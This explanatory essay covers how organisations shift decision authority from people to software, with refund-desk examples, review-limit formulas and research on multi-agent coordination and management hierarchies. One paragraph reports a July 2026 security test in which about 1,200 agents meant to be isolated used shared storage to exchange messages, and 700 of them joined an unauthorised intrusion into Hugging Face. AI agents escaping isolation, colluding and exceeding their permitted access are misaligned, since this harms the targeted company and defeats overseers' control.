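# Cognitive scalability and the shift of decision authority from people to algorithms in organisations

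## How organisations make decisions, and what algorithms take over

Cognitive scalability is the degree to which an organisation can make more decisions, at a given quality, without a proportional rise in human attention. This is a working definition, since management research has not settled on one. Firms, hospitals and public agencies have always relied on people to make decisions, and people can consider and settle only so many matters in a day. Software does not have this limit because a firm can run many copies of it at once. An organisation that lets software make some of its decisions can therefore make far more of them than its staff could consider. This shifts decision authority, the right to settle a matter and commit the organisation's resources to it, from people to algorithms. The decisions may concern customers, as with refunds and credit, or the organisation's own workers,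 in which case the practice is called algorithmic management.

### Why organisations divide their decisions

Accounts of how organisations make decisions usually start with Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics. Older economic theory treated the firm as a single, all-knowing entrepreneur who sought to maximise profit. Simon replaced this entrepreneur with cooperating decision-makers who have limited knowledge, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement, *Studies of Decision-Making Lead to Prize in Economics* (1978).

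In his prize lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) explained that the older theory of rational choice requires decision-makers to know every option and its consequences, to be certain how much each result is worth, and to compare all results on a single scale. Nobody meets these requirements, and Simon used the term bounded rationality for how people choose instead. Without a complete list of options, they have to search, and they stop at the first option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. They adjust their standard for "good enough" with experience, raising it when good options are plentiful and lowering it when they are scarce.

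Simon had run into the problem in Milwaukee in 1934–35, where the school board and the public works department jointly managed the city's playgrounds. Their heads seemed to agree on the aims but kept quarrelling over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervisors. The textbook solution was to shift funds until the last dollar did equal good in either use. They couldn't do this, because nobody could measure the good a dollar did in either use, and because they had different ideas of what a playground was. The public works administrator saw it as a patch of green in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place for children to play under adult guidance.

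One way round such limits is to divide the work. An organisation gives each specialist a piece small enough to think about and a goal concrete enough to check, then joins the pieces through reporting lines and authority. Simon saw organisations as a way for people to cope with how little any one of them can understand and calculate. In *What Simon Says*, a survey of Simon's work, Heukelom (2006) finds throughout it the idea that people distribute decisions to be more rational together than any of them could be alone. The hierarchies that interested Simon included computers as well as business firms.

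One drawback of dividing work among departments is that managers can see the same situation differently. Simon and his colleague Dearborn studied how executives interpreted the same business-school case. Those from sales and accounting saw a sales problem, while those from manufacturing saw a problem of internal organisation.

Software removes some of these limits and leaves others. It computes quickly and can take in more material than any clerk, but somebody still has to decide what to use it for. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, makes roughly this point about AI and Simon's theory: how to specify objectives and evaluate evidence may remain unresolved even when analysis takes little effort.

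### Who may decide what

Once an organisation has divided its decisions, it needs rules about who may make each one. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define a decision right as the right to decide on an action and to take it. An owner can also sell such a right and keep the proceeds, but an employee usually can't. For example, a machine operator may have the right to run and maintain a machine but not to sell it and keep the money. The firm delegates decision rights to employees, granting them authority that is limited and can be revoked. It has to work out who should receive each right and how to make sure they use it well.

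Jensen and Meckling address the first problem by bringing the decision right and the relevant knowledge together. A price or a quantity is easy to pass on, but the quirks of a particular machine are hard to pass on, partly because the recipient needs time to absorb them. A firm can pass the knowledge to the person who holds the right, or give the right to the person who has the knowledge. Algorithms are now another possible holder of the right, because the relevant knowledge may be in a database that software can search in a second and a manager would need a week to read.

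### The steps of a decision

A decision right can cover several pieces of work. At the refund desk of an imaginary online retailer, for example, ten clerks and a manager handle 1,000 claims a day. A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The desk can pay, send a replacement or refuse. The claim goes through six steps from the customer's message until the case is closed, and the retailer can give each step to a person or to software.

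| Step | If a person does it | If software does it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the case | A clerk reads the inbox and spots a refund claim | A program sorts messages by type |
| Predicting | The clerk guesses how likely the claim is to be false | A model estimates the chance from past claims |
| Judging what outcomes are worth | The manager weighs a lost £40 against a lost customer | A program estimates the customer's future spending and applies a written policy |
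| Choosing | The clerk decides to pay, replace or refuse | A program compares the estimate with a threshold |
| Acting | The clerk enters the payment | The payment system sends the money |
| Reviewing | A supervisor rereads old cases | A program flags unusual patterns |

Other researchers divide the decision process differently. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, identify four steps: initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. They argue that when decision-makers do not bear the financial results of their decisions, organisations protect the owners by having some people propose and carry out decisions while others approve and monitor them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), writing from engineering in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and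 carrying it out. Each step can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, so an organisation can fully automate its analysis while people still select every action.

Prediction and judgement are easy to run together. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, separate them using the standard mathematics of choice under uncertainty. A decision-maker picks an action x, and its payoff u(x, θ) depends on some unknown state of the world θ. A prediction supplies a signal s, which turns the prior probabilities of the possible states into updated ones, F(θ | s). The best action is the x that maximises the average payoff:

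∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

Better prediction gives an organisation more accurate probabilities for what might happen. Judgement here means working out how good or bad each result of a decision would be, which takes effort. For example, when a bank is deciding whether to accept a doubtful card payment, a fraud score doesn't measure how much harm the bank does by turning away an honest customer.

The refund desk faces the same problem. Let p be the chance that a claim is false, a the loss from paying a false claim, and b the loss from refusing an honest one. Paying costs p × a on average and refusing costs (1 − p) × b, so the desk should pay whenever p is below b / (a + b). Suppose a is £40 and the manager sets b at £120, believing that a customer wrongly refused will shop elsewhere for years. The threshold is then 0.75. If the manager instead believes that few customers will leave over a refusal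 and sets b at £10, the threshold falls to 0.2. The desk should therefore pay a claim with a 30 per cent chance of being false in the first case but refuse it in the second, even though the prediction is the same.

In 2019 Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people could judge, because an AI could not work out what people value. That assumption has weakened. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, an article on cheap machine evaluation, describes software that scores a case against a criterion, ranks alternatives, or determines whether a case should be escalated to a person. Hill distinguishes these tasks from organisational judgement, which is deciding which grounds matter. The distinction seems right for the refund desk, where a program may estimate b very well without settling whether the retailer should treat big spenders more leniently than other customers.

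*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) shows that people will also delegate some decisions to machines even where human input would improve the result. Limited attention, which Simon emphasised, gives them a reason to do so.

Noticing that there is a decision to make is an undervalued part of decision-making. A clerk who sees that forty broken kettles all came from one warehouse, for example, has found a decision that nobody had asked for. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, call the ability to recognise a chance to start or improve something "opportunity judgment". In their model, this ability always complements tools that extend mental work.

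### Rules, scores and agents

Several kinds of software take over these steps. The oldest is the fixed rule, which somebody writes in advance, such as "refund any claim under £10 from a customer with no other claim this year". Simon had helped to design a fixed rule for setting production and employment levels. The designers assumed that costs followed a quadratic form, which reduced a nearly intractable calculation to a linear formula. The formula gave the best answer for a simplified world and a satisfactory one for the real world. Fixed rules do badly when their writers cannot foresee the cases. In the 1960s and 1970s, AI researchers built whole systems from experts' rules, but by the 1980s, as Agrawal and colleagues recount, it was clear that these systems could not handle the complexity of many real settings.

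A statistical scoring model gets its patterns from past cases instead. Given thousands of old claims and their outcomes, it returns a number for the new one, such as the 30 per cent above. A person or a rule must then supply the threshold that turns this number into a decision.

An AI agent plans and takes actions through software tools. At the refund desk, it could read the customer's message, ask for a photograph, look up the courier's record, pick a remedy and send the money, which covers most of the table above. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the term has no accepted definition: OpenAI's definition stresses that agents complete tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that language models direct their own processes and use of tools. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, now offers customer-service departments agents that predict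 returns and process refunds, according to the payments news site PYMNTS (*AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds*, 2026).

More sophisticated software does not necessarily have more authority. A simple rule that pays small claims without human approval has more authority than an advanced agent that only drafts replies for a clerk to send.

### Five arrangements

How much authority the software has depends on what a person must do before the decision takes effect. Engineers have graded automation this way since Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this history through to self-driving cars. Five arrangements are enough to describe decisions in organisations.

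Software has the smallest role in a decision when it only provides information. The clerk opens the kettle claim and sees the order history, the delivery record and the 30 per cent estimate, but no suggestion.

At the next stage, the software recommends paying the £40. The clerk, who still makes the payment, either follows the recommendation or overrides it with a different choice.

Under the third arrangement, software acts after approval. It prepares the payment and sends it once the clerk clicks. This can save a lot of time even though a person decides every case. PYMNTS reported in *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) that, to issue a discount code, an adviser at the cosmetics company used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes and now types a prompt. The tools took over only the clerical work, since the adviser still decided that the customer should have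 a code.

In the next arrangement, software acts unless a person vetoes it. It places the kettle refund in a queue and pays it after two hours if no clerk has stopped it. Algorithmic execution begins here, because the software carries out a decision without a person approving that particular case. A clerk who looks at a refund and lets it through has perhaps approved it by silence, but the software also pays refunds that no clerk has looked at.

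Finally, software acts and people audit later. The customer receives the £40 within seconds, and the following week a supervisor reads a sample of perhaps 50 of that day's 1,000 claims. The supervisor can change the threshold for future claims, but recovering money from a customer who lied is harder.

People still have a role in these last two arrangements, because somebody set the threshold and allowed the software to pay claims below it. Hill describes this as a policy that pre-authorises actions. The human decision comes earlier and covers a class of claims, most of which nobody has made yet.

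A single claims desk can also mix arrangements, with an algorithm paying claims under £50 unaided and sending larger ones to a clerk. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) includes such a mixture as one of its five levels. At that level the user is an "approver", whom the agent involves only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent. At the highest level the user is an "observer", who can read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. Under the definition above, an agent with an approver already performs algorithmic execution in every case it does not refer.

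The arrangements above describe only who must approve a case under the rules. A clerk who clicks "approve" on 100 claims a day without reading them keeps formal authority, meaning the right on paper to decide. But real authority, meaning effective control over what happens, may already have passed to the software.

Under the first three arrangements, a clerk has to attend to every claim, so ten times as many claims will eventually require many more clerks, however good the software is. The last two arrangements might not require many more. Can decision-making scale this way without the decisions getting worse? If it can, should the authority to decide move to the software along with the work?

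## What cognitive scalability means and what limits it

Cognitive scalability is a matter of degree, and one simple way to measure it is to compare growth in the number of decisions with growth in the staff time spent on them. Suppose the refund desk's claims rise from 1,000 to 10,000 a day and its error rate stays the same. If the staff spend ten times as many minutes on claims, the desk's decision-making doesn't scale at all. If they spend twice as many, it scales fairly well, and if they spend no more than before, it scales completely. The error rate has to stay the same because a desk could otherwise handle the extra claims by paying all of them without checking.

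### Neighbouring ideas

The closest earlier expression to "cognitive scalability" is "scalable cognition", which Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) use in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* when discussing the cheap general-purpose thinking that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now supply. Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade use "cognitive reapportionment" to mean reallocating decision rights between people and systems that can decide independently. Their term refers to moving authority, whereas cognitive scalability concerns how many decisions an organisation can make once it has moved some. The words "cognitive" and "scalability" also appear together in data visualisation research, but with a different meaning. *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (2020), for example, examines the mental effort of reading larger and larger network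 diagrams.

People now use "scalability" mainly for software and computer systems, although the Oxford English Dictionary's 1977 example of "scalable", reprinted in *Big is Fragile* (2016), is about lasers. The term usually describes a relationship between the size of a problem and the effort of dealing with it, which *Scalability in Visualization* (2022) sets out formally. A system scales if the effort stays reasonable as the problem grows. In cognitive scalability, the size of the problem is the number of decisions, and the effort is human attention. A claims system that runs on a thousand servers without slowing down scales in the computing sense, but it has no cognitive scalability if a clerk must approve every claim.

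Productivity per worker also differs from cognitive scalability. The L'Oréal adviser who now issues a discount code with one prompt instead of 15 screens is far more productive. But issuing ten times as many codes still takes ten times as many prompts. Each decision takes less attention, but the total attention required still grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

Ordinary economies of scale lower a firm's average cost by spreading a fixed cost over more output. AI suits this well because, as Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) points out in *AI and the Economy*, a model is expensive to develop and cheap to replicate. If the retailer pays £60,000 a year for its claims software, the software costs 60p a claim at 100,000 claims and 6p at a million. The retailer would make this saving even if its clerks still spent four minutes reading every claim.

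### The review limit

How many cases can an organisation handle if people must look at some of them? Let H be the minutes that people have for reviewing cases in a day, s the share of cases that reach a person, and t the minutes each of those cases takes. N cases then require s × t × N minutes of human work. The organisation runs out of people when this equals H, so the most it can handle is

N = H / (s × t)

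A clerk at the refund desk has about 400 minutes a day and spends 4 on each claim. If the clerk reads every claim, s is 1 and the limit is 100 claims a day, so the desk needs ten clerks to handle 1,000. If software settles 95 per cent of claims and escalates the rest to a person, s falls to 5 per cent and one clerk can cover 400 / (0.05 × 4) = 2,000 claims a day, twice what the entire desk handles now.

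That is an enormous improvement, but the desk only gets it once. If the business grows to 20,000 claims and the software still escalates 5 per cent of them, 1,000 claims reach a person every day and the retailer is back to ten clerks. With s fixed, human work grows in proportion to volume, no matter how small s is. By the working definition, a desk that always escalates 5 per cent is twenty times as productive as the old one and no more scalable. To go on growing with a single clerk, it has to keep lowering the share:

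| Claims a day | Share that one clerk can review | Claims reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 |
| 200,000 | 0.05% | 100 |

Reducing t also helps, up to a point. Software can do this by putting the photograph, the courier's record and the customer's history on one screen. Some work is also much quicker to check than to do. Most people can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, for example. A refund claim is not much quicker to check than to decide, because the clerk has to look at the same photograph and ask the same questions. If a manager cuts t to five seconds, the clerk is probably clicking "approve" without checking the claim.

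Scalability therefore depends mostly on s. The retailer can lower s without reducing quality only by getting software that judges more of the claims correctly. Otherwise, it has to accept more mistakes in claims that nobody reads. Growth can also raise s, since a bigger retailer has new products, kinds of customer and frauds that don't resemble its past claims.

Auditing a random sample of decisions after the fact measures their quality but doesn't correct errors outside the sample. A supervisor who reads 50 random claims learns about as much about the error rate whether they come from 1,000 claims or 100,000, so the share reviewed can fall as the business grows. But if 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, the desk makes 20 mistakes at 1,000 claims a day and 2,000 at 100,000, and the supervisor finds about one either way. An organisation can therefore scale this way only if it can tolerate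 a known error rate and doesn't owe every person a correct decision.

People also do work that the formula leaves out, such as writing the refund policy, choosing the threshold and repairing the system. Hasan and colleagues give the example of Debrief, a tool at the bank Morgan Stanley. About forty seconds after a client meeting, it gives an adviser a summary, a draft email and updated records, which used to take thirty minutes. Debrief looks simple to the adviser, but it depends on data pipelines built for regulators, procedures for managing the model's risks, and an oversight group from several disciplines. Hasan and colleagues argue that the complexity has moved from the adviser to these specialists, and that some of it comes back when something fails and only a person who understands the underlying system can find the fault.

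Whether this overhead prevents scaling depends on how it grows. If the same oversight group can serve ten times as many meetings, its work is a fixed amount, F, and the total is F + s × t × N. The overhead per decision then falls as volume rises. If the group has to investigate every odd case, it is doing reviews, and its hours belong in s × t × N. A firm that counts only its front-line clerks could easily believe it has scaled when it has moved the reviewing to another group.

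AI agents make this calculation harder, because an agent may take hundreds of actions before it finishes a job, and it isn't obvious what counts as one case. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that people can keep track of only a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that governments should outlaw large swarms. This would cap a manager's span of control, the number of subordinates, human or artificial, that one manager directs. The figure is Davenport's opinion, not a measurement, and it assumes that somebody has to follow everything the agents do, which means s = 1. A manager who sees only escalated problems could direct more agents, if the agents escalate the right problems.

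### Why more copies may not mean more output

The review limit comes from people. Depending on the work, software might also be limited by the need for coordination. A thousand refund claims need very little, since each copy of a program can settle one claim without information about the others. Deciding how to open a new warehouse is harder to split up because the choices of stock, staff and delivery routes affect one another. Even refund claims can be connected, as when forty of them are for broken kettles from the same place.

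*Organizing Intelligence*, by Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind (2026), builds an economic model around this difficulty. Firms in the model can employ people, AI systems or both. Good human workers are in fixed supply, so they can charge a premium, whereas a firm can copy an AI system's expertise as many times as it likes by paying for the computing. In the worked example, adding AI that is only as good as the average person lowers specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90, although everyone keeps their job.

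Human workers keep their jobs partly because a team can combine different strengths. For example, suppose a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The model combines the two scores using the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores. Either worker alone is worth 1.8, while an equal mix of the two is worth 5. Copies of one AI system have the same strengths and weaknesses, so adding more copies doesn't produce such a mix.

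Imas and colleagues then separate competence from coordination. Competence is skill at the task itself. Coordination is how well workers function together, including how much they lose in passing work to one another and how far their aims diverge. For a firm with m workers, competence L and average coordination y, they write

output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y × 1/(1+m)

The term with φ is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The term (1+m)^y is what workers gain by building on each other's output, and 1/(1+m) is the cost of spreading attention over more colleagues. To find the best size, take logarithms and differentiate with respect to m. The slope is

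φ/(1+m)² − (1−y)/(1+m)

and it reaches zero when 1 + m = φ/(1−y). The firm size with the highest output per worker is therefore

m* = φ/(1−y) − 1

With φ = 1.75 and y = 0.75, this gives 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6. Each coder produces 5.0 units in a firm of six, compared with 3.6 working alone and 4.8 in a firm of twelve. Twelve coders therefore produce more as two firms of six than as one firm.

L doesn't appear in the formula for m*, so a firm whose workers all become twice as competent produces twice as much, but its best size stays at six. Likewise, when Imas and colleagues make the AI better than every person at both coding and writing but leave its coordination unchanged, the best AI-only firm still has about seven copies. This suggests that highly capable software doesn't necessarily scale just because firms can copy it.

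Better coordination, by contrast, raises the best size from 16.5 at y = 0.9 to 174 at y = 0.99, and the size goes to infinity as y approaches 1. Past 1 the formula no longer applies, because workers gain more from their colleagues' output than they lose to divided attention, and each extra worker makes all the others more productive. Imas and colleagues call such AI "supercooperative". If the market is big enough to buy everything it makes, production concentrates in one giant AI firm. In a small market, demand runs out first. If coordination keeps improving, the giant firm may even shrink, because fewer agents can produce all that customers want.

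There is some reason to think AI could get past 1. People have limited memories, struggle to put some of what they know into words, and have their own careers to look after. Copies of a model share the same internal settings, can hand over their complete working notes, and may all pursue one objective. Imas and colleagues leave it as an empirical question. They say that "these scenarios are not empirical forecasts" and admit that the formula above is a little ad hoc. They expect that regulation, competition between AI providers and capacity shortages would probably prevent anything like the single giant firm.

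The model also has no rule that a person must approve anything. A firm whose agents coordinated perfectly would still face the review limit if its customers or regulator required people to review a fixed share of the agents' decisions, or if the firm chose to require this out of caution.

### How well AI agents coordinate

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran one of the larger controlled comparisons between a single agent and teams of agents. They tested 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing, software engineering and planning in a game. There were four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked independently and the system pooled their results. In the second, a central agent assigned the work and checked it. In the other two, agents talked to each other directly, with a coordinator in one and without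 in the other. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, so a team couldn't do better simply by using more computation.

The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which splits into separate pieces, the centrally coordinated team did 80.8 per cent better than the single agent. On planning, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. On web browsing, agents that talked directly to each other did 9.2 per cent better. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to communication. A single agent sees the entire history, while a team has to compress it into messages, which use up some of the budget.

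Teams also tended to worsen performance once a single agent could already do more than about 45 per cent of a task, because there was less room for improvement and coordination still took effort. Single agents have improved a good deal since 2025, which makes it harder to scale by adding more of them. However, the statistical model behind this threshold accounts for only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance. It was much better at predicting the best arrangement for a task, which it did correctly in 87 per cent of cases held back for testing.

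Independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent checked the work. Simple probability helps explain why checking matters so much. Suppose ten agents each do one part of a job, each has a 2 per cent chance of making a mistake, and one mistake spoils the result. The job fails with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, roughly nine times the risk from one agent. If a checker catches three in four mistakes, the failure rate drops to about 5 per cent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a general version of this argument, in which unchecked errors can grow at most in proportion to the number of agents. The argument assumes that agents err independently, which is often untrue of copies of the same agent.

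Adding agents to argue over the same question seems to help even less. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimate how many agents in a team are really contributing something separate. If N agents have answers that correlate to degree ρ, the effective size of the team is

N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

If the correlation between agents (ρ) is 0.5, thirty agents are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, which is two. In the experiments, teams of up to thirty agents answered science, mathematics and reasoning questions, then revised their answers over two more rounds. On hard multiple-choice questions, thirty debating agents produced no more variety of answers than one. On mathematical word problems, thirty agents that did not read each other's answers were equivalent to about six independent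 agents, and debate reduced that to 1.8.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave some agents irrelevant text (answers to other questions) instead of other agents' answers. On the word problems, these agents improved about as much as agents that simply reread their own answers. The gains credited to debate may therefore come mostly from a second attempt. Of the remedies they tried, only mixing different models raised the limit on performance. Most of the models were small by current standards, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not apply to the best systems.

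The philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of swarms, groups of agents working in parallel, is more favourable. According to *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), Ord found that a swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, to match one agent, but could in theory finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents was worth only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. Imas and colleagues read this as a sign that AI is still well below their threshold, but note that the estimate leaves out the value of speed. A company with a tight deadline may be willing to pay twice as much for a faster answer.

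Speed also has a limit when steps depend on each other. If a job has 100 equal steps and 20 of them must happen in sequence, no swarm can finish it in less time than those 20 steps take. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates such jobs as networks of steps, where each step can start once the steps before it are complete. The study finds that, under suitable conditions, it is possible to predict roughly which swarm structure will perform best. This suggests that some coordination failures result from poor planning and could be avoided with better design.

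In 2026, OpenAI used a swarm of about 10,000 agents to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, but it is unclear whether their cooperation was responsible. Imas and colleagues cite an interview in which Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents that could work for longer. Brown added that agents in training easily settle into working separately instead of dividing the labour.

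Agents can also coordinate on the wrong aims. According to Imas and colleagues, during security tests in July 2026, some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and came to share false beliefs about how the test was graded, and 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. To scale, an organisation needs agents that not only communicate but also coordinate on its own aims, and somebody or something has to check that they do.

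### Whether checking can become cheap

That brings back the review limit, because until recently people did the checking. Hill cites Cao and colleagues (2026), who argue that AI has made documents, code and proposals plentiful while the capacity to evaluate them remains scarce. Companies still rely on expert gatekeepers and occasional reviews, which suited a time when people produced less.

The opposing view is that software can do the checking too. In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that returns a decision and a probability instead of prose. The name refers to William Stanley Jevons, the economist known for observing that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. TypeSafe reports that Jev is much faster and cheaper than ordinary language models, and it expects cheap machine intelligence to lead to many new uses.

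In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill considers a more careful hypothesis, that organisations will evaluate far more than they do today if machine evaluation becomes cheap enough, they have enough unmet demand for it, and other costs don't outweigh the saving. A firm could check all of its transactions instead of a tenth, or test a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three. Hill treats TypeSafe's figures as a vendor's claims. The price of running the model is only part of the cost of a check, since people may still have to assemble the evidence, specify the criteria and deal with exceptions.

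Automated checking would help the refund desk by lowering s. Suppose the first program escalates 5 per cent of claims and a second program correctly settles four out of five of those. Only 1 per cent of all claims would then reach the clerk, who could cover 400 / (0.01 × 4) = 10,000 claims a day instead of 2,000. If later programs kept lowering this share as volume grew, the desk would have real cognitive scalability.

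Inexpensive checking can also make more work for people. Suppose the retailer starts screening all of its 100,000 daily deliveries for damage, and the software escalates 1 per cent of them. Reviewing those 1,000 cases would take 4,000 minutes, enough work for ten clerks. The escalated share would have fallen from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, but people would have ten times as much work as when one clerk covered 2,000 claims. Hill raises this possibility without claiming that it is typical, and calls for field studies of how human review changes when firms move from sampling to checking everything.

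A deeper objection is that a second program may be a weak check on the first. Hill cites a study by Kohli (2026) in which nine leading AI judges, from seven families of models, supplied about as much information as two independent votes because they tended to make the same mistakes. So the second program at the refund desk might approve a claim for the same bad reason that the first nearly did. Adding more programs also cannot recover a fact that somebody left out of the file.

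Somebody still has to choose the criteria, but this limits scaling less than it seems to, because a manager can decide once that the retailer will give new customers the benefit of the doubt, and software can apply that decision to a million claims. The manager's work is part of F. Cases are harder when nobody can tell that the criterion is wrong until they have looked at the claim, and each of these still takes a clerk four minutes.

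## What cheap machine reasoning does to layers of management

If software settles most of the refund desk's claims, people still have to decide the rest. Authority over these claims could move up to a few managers, or down to clerks who can now consult a capable program. It could also end up with fewer people altogether. Economists have mostly studied this by asking who in an organisation knows how to solve which problems. In their models, whoever knows how to solve a problem usually has the authority to decide it.

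### How knowledge creates layers

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) sets out the standard model. Matching a problem with someone who can solve it is often hard. A clerk with an odd refund claim, for example, may not know what sort of expertise it needs. In the model, the organisation therefore has workers try every problem first. They learn to solve the common ones and refer the rest to an expert who specialises in harder problems.

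Learning is expensive, so it makes sense for a few experts to learn the rare problems on everyone's behalf. But each question also uses up an expert's time, which is a reason for workers to learn more themselves. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version of the model with a simple formula for the span of control. Let z be the share of problems that a worker can solve alone, and h the time an expert spends on each question, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a problem. An expert with n workers runs out of time when h × n × (1 − z) = 1, so

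n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

A clerk at the refund desk spends four minutes on a claim. Suppose the clerks can settle 80 per cent of claims alone and the manager spends two minutes on each of the others, so h is 0.5. Then n = 1 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 10, so the desk has ten clerks and one manager.

Training clerks to settle more claims is worthwhile if it costs less than the manager's time it saves. Suppose the manager costs £300 a day, and clerks who can settle 90 per cent of claims cost an extra £10 a day each, or £100 for all ten. They would refer 100 claims a day instead of 200, which frees half the manager's day, worth £150. The training pays for itself, and the manager can direct twenty clerks. But if a chat system cuts each question to one minute, the training saves only £75, less than it costs. Clerks then learn less and refer more decisions to the manager. If a searchable handbook also cuts the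 cost of learning to £5 a clerk, the training is worthwhile again and clerks make more of the decisions.

The same reasoning can justify adding another layer. Suppose the manager can't answer 50 of the day's 200 questions. A legal specialist who spends two minutes on each needs 100 minutes, so one specialist can serve four such managers a day. This is probably cheaper than teaching four managers law they would rarely use.

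Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, tested these predictions on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 interviewers phoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without head office's permission, who decided on hiring and new products, and how many people reported to them directly. Managers had more autonomy in firms with software that gave them quick access to company data, and production workers had more autonomy in firms with computer-aided design and manufacturing. Such information technology was also associated with wider spans of control. Intranets, which make communication easier, were associated with less autonomy for both managers and workers.

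Firms that already trusted their plant managers might have bought more software, so Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, where the German software company SAP is based. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to adopt this kind of software, and the results became stronger when the analysis used distance. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's survey of the wider literature, reports that early evidence supports many of the approach's main implications.

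AI is harder to classify than a database or an intranet. It can help a clerk find an answer, serve as the expert the clerk consults, or replace the clerk and send questions to the manager.

### AI as a worker and AI as an expert

In Ide and Talamàs's model, a firm can rent as many AI agents as it likes, all with the same knowledge, while human time stays scarce. An agent can work at the bottom of the firm, where it takes on problems and refers the hard ones to a human expert, or at the top, where it answers human workers' questions. AI that can act alone can do either job, or work without any human, but AI that can only advise can work only at the top.

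The effects depend on the AI's level of knowledge. Ide and Talamàs call AI basic if its knowledge roughly equals that of people who were workers before it arrived, and advanced if it roughly equals that of people who were experts then.

Basic AI that can act alone takes over routine work and lowers workers' wages. Cheap human and AI workers need experts to help them, so the most knowledgeable human workers become experts. The best original experts switch to helping AI agents, which leaves the remaining human workers with less knowledgeable people to ask. Ide and Talamàs see signs of this in investment banking, where Beane and Anthony (2024) found that junior analysts grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks the juniors used to help with.

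Advanced AI that can act alone concentrates authority over hard cases in fewer people, whereas basic AI spreads it to more. Advanced AI can answer the least knowledgeable workers' questions at low cost, so the weakest experts return to routine work. The most knowledgeable people still gain, because they can leave routine work to AI agents and spend their own time on problems the agents can't solve.

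AI that can only advise helps workers rather than competing with them, because it lets them solve harder problems without a human expert. It may compete with the experts. The difference in pay can be large. The table gives earnings calculated from the model's equations, assuming that people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, h is 0.5 and a solved problem is worth 1. The basic AI can solve 42.5 per cent of problems and the advanced AI 85 per cent.

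| | Least knowledgeable person earns | Most knowledgeable person earns |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI, can act alone | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Basic AI, can only advise | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced AI, can act alone | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI, can only advise | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Total output is always higher when the AI can act alone. A regulator who limits AI to giving advice would therefore give up some output in return for more equal pay.

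Spans of control can also widen or narrow. In the same example, the most knowledgeable expert directs 8.5 human workers before AI arrives, then 3.5 agents with basic AI or 13.3 with advanced AI, because less knowledgeable agents need help more often. The least knowledgeable of the original experts goes from two workers to 3.5 agents with basic AI. But the main version of the model allows only two layers, so it has no middle managers to remove. It also assumes there is always more work to do. If computing became so plentiful that work ran out, everyone who knew less than the AI would be unemployed.

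Human experts can become more valuable even when AI refers fewer problems to them. In *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026), AI is better than people at some parts of a problem and worse at others. Suppose AI attempts 100 problems and refers 40 to people, who can solve ten of them. An improved AI solves 15 of those 40 itself, including three that people could have solved. People now receive 25 problems and solve seven, so their success rate rises from 25 to 28 per cent. They do less of the total work, but each hour of their time produces more. If the AI had improved mostly on problems that people could already solve, their time would have become less valuable.

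### When people have to check the AI

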